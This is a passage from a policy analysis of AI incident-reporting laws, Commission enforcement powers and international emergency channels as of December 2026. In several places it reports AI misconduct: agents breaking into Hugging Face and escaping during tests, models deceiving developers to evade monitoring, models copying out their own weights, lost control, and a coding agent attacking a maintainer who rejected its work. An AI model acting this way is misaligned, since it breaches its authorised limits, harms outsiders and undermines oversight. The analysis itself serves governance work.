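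### Who must report, and how fast

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of such models that have signed it | The same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
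| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Unclear, because most high-risk rules now start later |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

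Both EU duties depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). An incident is serious if an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

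Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, but the article sets no deadline in days.

The Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines, and a provider that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The count starts when the company learns, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved. For the Hugging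 Face intrusion, five days from OpenAI's discovery of its own part would have ended on 25 July. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to file one.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices. Under the article, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the incident's cause, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Six days earlier, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect. It postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been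 published* gives 2 August 2028. The postponed obligations are in a different chapter from Article 73, so it is unclear whether providers must already report.

California's law applies to a "critical safety incident", and the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
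- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

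New York copied these definitions but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period also starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by putting off a formal finding. In both states, a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

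Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies these state laws cover, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. As of 26 January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to exceed California's computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. A company could lose far more from an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June. The state reporting duties may not last, because the Trump administration wants one federal law instead of differing state rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

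California's law names only American authorities as further recipients of a report. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to match the OECD's reporting framework where possible. That would make reports from different countries easier to compare, but nobody would have to send the OECD a copy.

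### Eight questions for deciding whether to involve other countries

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They compared rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and built a framework of eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
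2. Does an existing legal exclusion, for example for military use, put it out of scope?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
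6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard", which means that no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt, much as WHO's rules require states to report certain diseases from the first case. Otherwise, escalation generally requires severe harm that is spreading across borders. A near miss leads to an alert.

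The framework leaves out several factors that officials might expect, including whether anyone intended the harm. Investigators can rarely establish intent in the first hours. WHO's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then asked how the framework would have classified ten incidents, and what evidence would have supported each classification at different times. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the classification would change.

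| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
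| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to write fake news | Escalate |
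| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best where AI's part in a single severe event was clear, as in the espionage case. The results for Grok and ChatGPT are less reliable. The paper reports that each case escalated because its combined harm across categories was severe enough, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining these scores, so the assessors evidently relied on their own judgement.

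The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the framework's questions. Nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and one already knew some toxicology, so the case failed the first question and never reached the weapons trigger. In an emergency, AI's role will often be unconfirmed on the first day. The filter is useful because without it an international body might hear about every plot whose suspects had a chatbot account. But the framework has no provisional outcome. An assessor could keep such a case open for a day while the leading developers searched their records, much as WHO gives governments 24 hours to respond to a request for verification.

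In the school shooting case, AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause, and the crime was local and needed no international response. Discarding the case is therefore reasonable under the framework's criteria. But if the allegation is true, a company saw a credible danger and told nobody who could act. An emergency procedure depends on people passing on such warnings, and none of the eight questions would identify a company that repeatedly failed to do so.

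The test is weak evidence that the framework would work in practice. The researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, so a "correct" result was one that matched their own view. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and recommend exercises with outside participants. They did not include a large set of minor incidents, which would have shown how often the framework raises false alarms. None of the ten incidents was the release of a dangerous model. The framework also does not specify which body should receive an escalated case, who would decide what to do, or what powers they would have.

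### Four reasons the laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues' comparison with existing laws is more useful than the test. They identify four design patterns that cause officials to miss incidents.

Most importantly, the rules tend to require a report only after harm is confirmed. A company may see that thieves have copied its weights, or that its model has helped a user with a weapon, but it cannot see what the thieves or the user do next. Police or doctors may later see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that such cases will typically come to light only after severe and irreversible harm has spread.

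Laws that require reports only after harm occurs have advantages, because a death is easier to establish than a danger and officials receive fewer reports that come to nothing. The researchers therefore reserve early triggers for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a model that can help design weapons would meet all three conditions.

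The paper slightly understates the gap in California's reporting rules and slightly overstates the one in Europe's. The Californian definition it quotes also counts thefts of weights that lead to property damage, but that definition comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The duty to report a theft applies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The paper also describes California's rule on deceptive models as the only current trigger that needs no confirmed harm, but the EU Code's five-day deadline expressly covers the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out. A company might still argue that a theft that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

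The second pattern is judging each incident alone. If criminals used a newly released model to attack 300 small clinics, each attack might be too small to meet a reporting threshold. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

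Some thresholds are also hard to apply under pressure. To decide whether a model has infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, a company must first work out which obligations apply and what would breach them. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but so high that they exclude many serious events. The EU's financial rules use several lower measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of over 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. An AI body could adapt these measures for attacks on hospitals or payment systems.

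The last pattern concerns harm that has no clear beginning or end, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. If every case triggered a response, officials would be on constant alert, but they still need some threshold for acting. Banks handle fraud by setting a tolerable level of losses and escalating when losses exceed it. The same method could help in a fast emergency, because a sudden rise in a familiar kind of attack might be the first sign that criminals have a new model. However, the method requires a reliable baseline, and private companies own most of the data.

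Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which the developers' own systems had not detected. A body that relied only on company reports would miss similar operations, even if every developer supplied complete data.

### A dangerous model with no known victim

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on 1 February 2027. Three days later a university laboratory finds that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of anyone who has used it that way. The developer has signed the EU Code, and the model is large enough for every law to apply.

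| Rule | No known victim | One death later linked to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the EU Code | No incident report, but an updated risk report to the AI Office | Report within 10 days |
| Article 73 | No report | Report only if a high-risk system was involved |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No report | Probably no report, since the catastrophic threshold is more than 50 people |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Alert at most, unless a real user has received such help | Immediate escalation |

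The states' 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to an event that meets the definition of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk. New York's "reasonable belief" standard has the same limit, because the developer must believe that an incident has already occurred. The laboratory could send its own report to California, where officials may review reports from the public but do not have to.

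The EU would probably get the first official notice through the Model Report, in which signatories of the Code explain why a model's risks are acceptable. A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that new evidence has seriously weakened that explanation. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to write the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. If the update took two weeks, the AI Office would receive it on 25 February, 24 days after the release. By then, copies could have spread too widely to recall, as DeepSeek-R1's had within a week.

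Governments might learn of the danger sooner if the developer had found it before the release. Under the Code, the AI Office normally receives the first Model Report, which includes the results of the developer's safety tests, by the time a model goes on the market. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by then, and New York soon will. None of these documents would help governments learn of a danger the developer had missed.

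The framework would also do little about the laboratory's finding. Gomez and colleagues' weapons trigger covers only assistance observed "in production use", meaning that a real user has received it. Since the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, the trigger might never be met, however dangerous the model was.

A reporting trigger for released models therefore has to accept test results as evidence. This would cause more false alarms, because a laboratory can mistake an alarming answer for one that is useful to an attacker. California sensibly excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, but biologists would need time to check whether it is. One compromise is to send a confidential alert when the first laboratory reports a finding and escalate only if a second laboratory confirms it.

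### Each company sets its own danger threshold

Another possible trigger is a company's own finding that a model has become dangerous. Mengesha describes the thresholds that the largest developers already use to make such findings: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each company has committed to withhold a model that reaches one of its thresholds until the required safeguards are in place.

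These thresholds would be hard to use as an international alarm because each company sets them for its own decisions and treats hacking, biology and other dangers separately. An incident that crosses these categories might not meet any of the thresholds. California requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds, and signatories of the EU Code must describe and justify theirs. Neither California nor the Code sets a common threshold, so one company could rate a model "critical" while another considers it acceptable.

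Mengesha doesn't measure how far the thresholds differ, but figures that Gomez and colleagues collected on psychological harm illustrate the problem. The 500,000 people OpenAI reported as at risk were about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions with Claude. The companies were looking for different things, and OpenAI counted people while Anthropic counted conversations, so an official could not tell from these figures which product was more dangerous.

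A company's threshold may also depend on its competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a developer relax its required safeguards if another company passed the same capability threshold without them. This protects a cautious company from losing customers to a careless one. But in an emergency, when governments most need those safeguards, one reckless release could lead other developers to relax them on several models.

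Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of hypothetical emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies have reasons to refuse, since a written plan limits their freedom and vagueness helps them bargain with regulators. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts, and making companies post bonds they would lose if they failed to act. Even without bonds, the authority could ask every developer at what point it would report the model in the example above, and to whom.

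## Who can restrict a model, and which channels link governments, as of December 2026

A government that receives a report about a dangerous model still needs the legal power to restrict that model. The European Commission gained detailed powers over advanced models on 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly used them only to request information. In June, the US government used export controls to cut off two models within hours. Governments have no shared channel through which they can order a restriction, and the United States and China have only announced plans for a line to discuss AI incidents.

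### From alert to fine in the EU

Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers (copy of the law in Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), but they cannot use those powers themselves. Central enforcement avoids the problem of early 2020, when each government imposed its own export ban, but it also makes every case depend on one office in Brussels.

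The European Commission publishes the EU AI Act article by article on its website. *Article 90* covers expert alerts, *Article 91* requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations, *Article 93* measures against a model, and *Article 101* fines.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to agree to an alert, which means 31 people when every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the answer arrives.

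Two weeks is a long time after a model's release, but the panel's members can begin preparing an alert whenever they choose, whereas only the Director-General can convene WHO's Emergency Committee. The panel can also adopt a silence procedure, as governments did for the 2020 vaccine contracts, so it does not have to wait for 31 replies.

The AI Office can also act without an alert. It can demand documents from a company to check compliance with the Act, and the Commission sets the deadline. If the documents are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

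Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company may have to give evaluators access to the model's weights, the servers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators directly, or choose outside experts from a standing list, so it doesn't have to hold a new selection during an emergency.

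Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may hold talks with the company first, and the Commission can make any promises to reduce a systemic risk binding. The article sets no deadlines. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article does not expressly attach that condition to a withdrawal. A company could object that withdrawal is the harsher measure and so must require at least as much evidence.

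If a company refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. A developer that ignored a request to withdraw a model could therefore keep it online for three weeks or more before facing a fine, and could then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine.

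### Interim measures

The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The finding of infringement need only be prima facie, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

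| Step | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete alert |
| Information request | A need to check compliance | The Commission sets one for the reply |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information or a systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board | The Commission sets one for access, but none applies to the evaluation |
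| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | None |
| Interim measures | Urgency and an apparent breach | None, and no expiry date |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | The company has at least 21 days to respond first |

On paper, the Commission could issue such an order on the day it learned of a danger. WHO's Director-General has no comparable power, because his recommendations are not binding. But the Commission can order an interim measure only if there is an apparent breach of the law, whereas the Director-General can declare a PHEIC because of a danger alone. A developer might follow every rule and still release a model that later proves dangerous. The Commission could argue that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger they missed is itself evidence of a breach.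 That argument would be weaker for a smaller model whose provider lacks those duties.

The clause on interim measures sets no expiry date and requires no later review by a committee, although both limits apply to the Commission's other urgent acts. If the Commission wrongly restricted a company's model, the company would have to persuade the Commission to lift the restriction or go to court.

The power could be open to legal challenge. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A company could argue that a power to ban a model goes well beyond such arrangements. If a court agreed, the Commission would have to rely on a request under Article 93, followed by a fine weeks later if the company refused.

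For models that were on the market before August 2025, the AI Office's full enforcement powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. These models include DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025.

### What the Commission did after the summer's intrusions

The Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had notified the EU of the intrusion under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), 34 days after OpenAI's acknowledgement.

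The Commission did not name the recipients. The requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor the models' use after release. They also covered what access outside evaluators get and whether companies follow the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). These are sensible questions for any advanced developer, but they are broader than an inquiry into one intrusion.

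On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises that report, says the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a second round. A later article, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), dates them to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

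Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's acknowledgement.

This pace does not show that the Commission would be slow in an emergency. OpenAI had already stopped the test and begun shutting down the models involved when the Commission gained its powers, so there was no attack to halt. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or order interim measures without opening a formal investigation. A formal investigation establishes who was at fault and may end in a fine, which the Commission has five years to impose. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Office with the Commission's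 enforcement of its rules for large online platforms. Under those rules, the Commission opened its first case within months and imposed no fines in the first year.

The record raises doubts about how quickly the AI Office can establish facts. In an emergency, it would have to ask companies the same kinds of questions and assess the answers within hours. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced ones. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen maintains that existing law can deal with rogue AI systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The Commission has not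 yet tested that claim under time pressure.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and several lawyers said in October that the exemption therefore protects the companies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

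The definition supports the lawyers' argument for unreleased models, because it exempts a model only until it goes on the market. A company testing a model it already sells would have a weaker case. OpenAI's notification does not settle the question, since a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. If developers needed a regulator's approval for each experiment, they would run fewer, including fewer of the hacking tests that reveal dangerous abilities. However, the summer's incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

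The dispute matters even more for open-weight models, because governments can do most before a developer publishes the weights. The clause on interim measures lets the Commission keep a model off the market. But if the Act does not cover an unreleased model, its developer can hardly have breached the Act by building it, and the Commission would have no infringement on which to base an order. If a company launched its model in the EU as a hosted service first, the exemption would no longer apply because the model would already be on the market, and the Commission would have a chance to act before the weights were published. It would have no such chance if the developer published the weights on the first day.

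### What the United States can order

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export control. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

An export control is a poor tool against domestic criminals because it restricts only foreigners' access. Americans lost access to the two models in June only because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality.

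The federal government is more permissive toward open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it places no restrictions on them, and that its July 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value". The president has also signed an executive order creating a framework for companies to work with the government on risks from their models. This cooperation could help before a release if the developer is willing to wait.

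The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would create a more direct power to shut down large developers' models, but that power would not cover copies of weights the developers had already published.

California and New York rely mainly on safety plans, incident reports and fines. A December 2025 executive order challenged state AI laws, but generally only an act of Congress can override them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). State officials might therefore receive the first report of an incident while the federal government held the power to stop the model, so an international body would need contacts at both levels.

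### China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They divide the response into the four phases China also uses for floods and epidemics: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. They also recommend automatic monitoring of what users ask a model and how it answers, which is practical only for hosted models.

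China's strongest control comes before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any public AI service that could influence public opinion, so regulators can hold back a service that fails. But the assessment covers matters such as political values, discrimination and reliability, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and plans for what a developer will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

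Some Chinese organisations have started on this voluntarily. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can lead to limits on a model's development or release. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers do not have to adopt it, but its thresholds could give Chinese and foreign experts something specific to compare.

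### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Most of the companies that build the strongest models are in the United States and China, so a channel between them matters more than any other. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

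In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the two governments.

Analysts disagree about what the talks should attempt. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks they could produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on hacking, biosecurity and the theft of models. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants agreements to limit AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals premature. They want technical experts from each side to share testing methods and safeguards regularly, without bargaining, and perhaps to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens.

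Their caution makes sense for limits on development, which neither government could easily verify. It is less convincing for emergency contacts, because a promise to answer an urgent question within a day would not require either government to hold back its models or reveal its research. In a crisis, officials who already knew their counterparts could also judge more easily whether an answer was honest.

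In September, before a two-day summit in Washington, US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By early December there was no public sign that the line was operating. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China.

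Even a working line between Washington and Beijing might carry little technical detail. Anthropic gave no Chinese institution access to Mythos Preview, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for it. Washington would hesitate to describe a flaw that Chinese hackers could exploit, and Beijing would have similar worries. The two sides could still tell each other that an attack was under way, which software it affected, and whether they believed the other government was responsible. Responsibility could be the most urgent question if an AI agent attacked a power grid and nobody knew who had launched the agent.

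### The institutes' network and the United Nations

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024 to share research and improve testing. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members. China was not a founder. The members are developing common ways to evaluate models and document the results.

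The network could help with verification because its members employ people who can test advanced models. A common testing method would make one institute's findings useful to the others. But the network's stated purpose is research, and it has no power to restrict a model. An institute that finds something alarming can tell its own government and may choose to tell the others.

The UN General Assembly created two newer bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write an annual report on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other participants, and is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both include countries that the network leaves out. However, the panel advises without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue meets yearly, far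 too rarely for an emergency.

The UN Security Council can meet at short notice and make binding decisions about threats to international peace. But the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block a measure against one of its own companies.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can share | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Testing methods, safeguards and views on risk | No |
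| US-China incident line | The two governments, once it works | Details of AI incidents | No such power announced |
| Institutes' network | Member institutes | Research and testing methods | No |
| UN scientific panel | Its experts, through their reports | Published evidence | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | Policies and experience | No |

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU and 20 other countries support the idea, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The United States resists international rules, and President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November, officials in Brussels were hoping for progress on a global agreement after the US midterm elections.

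Without American support, a monitoring body could still test any open-weight model as soon as its developer published it, whether the developer was American or Chinese. It would need voluntary cooperation to examine an unreleased American model or to learn that one had escaped during a test.

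## A standing procedure for an AI body, worked through ten days

Governments do not yet have a shared channel for restricting a model, but researchers, companies and policy institutes have proposed ways to prepare for an AI emergency. Most of them want contact points, common report forms and joint exercises. They largely leave open who would declare an emergency, how governments could overrule that decision, and when the measures would end. Rules from the health and EU cases can fill those gaps.

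### The proposals so far

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the United States and China will accept binding AI rules before a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment. An AI agreement would settle its scope and main duties in advance, with separate modules for different crises. Governments would also give themselves powers, subject to the courts and public scrutiny, to demand data and impose temporary restrictions once a defined trigger was met.

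A ready draft treaty saves weeks of writing, but governments would still have to agree to it during a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an existing organisation can activate its own emergency protocol without waiting for a treaty.

The research organisation RAND has studied loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the handling of these incidents into detection, escalation and containment. They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

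*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends more specific measures. When AI systems cause harm by accident, for example by interacting faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers should stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading. When a system is working against its operators, officials should escalate step by step, from closer monitoring to network shutdowns and, at the extreme, power cuts. The plan does not cover detection and verification, although a government would want strong confirmation of the facts before cutting power.

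Zhang and colleagues suggest AI measures for each of China's four emergency phases. During the response, a company would suspend or restrict both staff and public access to a critically dangerous model. During recovery, investigators would look for failures without blaming individuals, so that staff speak honestly. Most of these tasks fall to one country's companies and agencies, and another government would still need a way to request them.

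In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* called for national contact points, common fields for incident reports, secure channels and cross-border exercises. It also called for laws that authorize governments in advance to take graduated measures, from requesting information to limiting computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft wants the US government to be able to halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. But the company would exempt open-weight models from government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet, even though governments cannot reverse the release of such models.

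The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes the strongest powers. Countries facing a potentially catastrophic risk would jointly suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments and restrict flows of money and technology. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Chinese companies and foreign academics contributed to the report. The report cites WHO's Emergency Committee as a precedent, but neither that committee nor WHO's Director-General can order countries to do anything, so the precedent does not support such powers.

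A year later, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggested more modest mechanisms for incidents: specialist contact points, criteria for escalation, deadlines for responding and joint exercises. It also used public information to assess the preparations of 24 countries. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring risks, around 40 per cent for emergency response, and fewer than 30 per cent for notifying other countries and exercising together. Public information can miss confidential arrangements and cannot show whether a plan works, but the figures suggest that many governments could notice a danger without having a practised way to warn other countries.

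### A pilot that rated 13 of 65 capabilities

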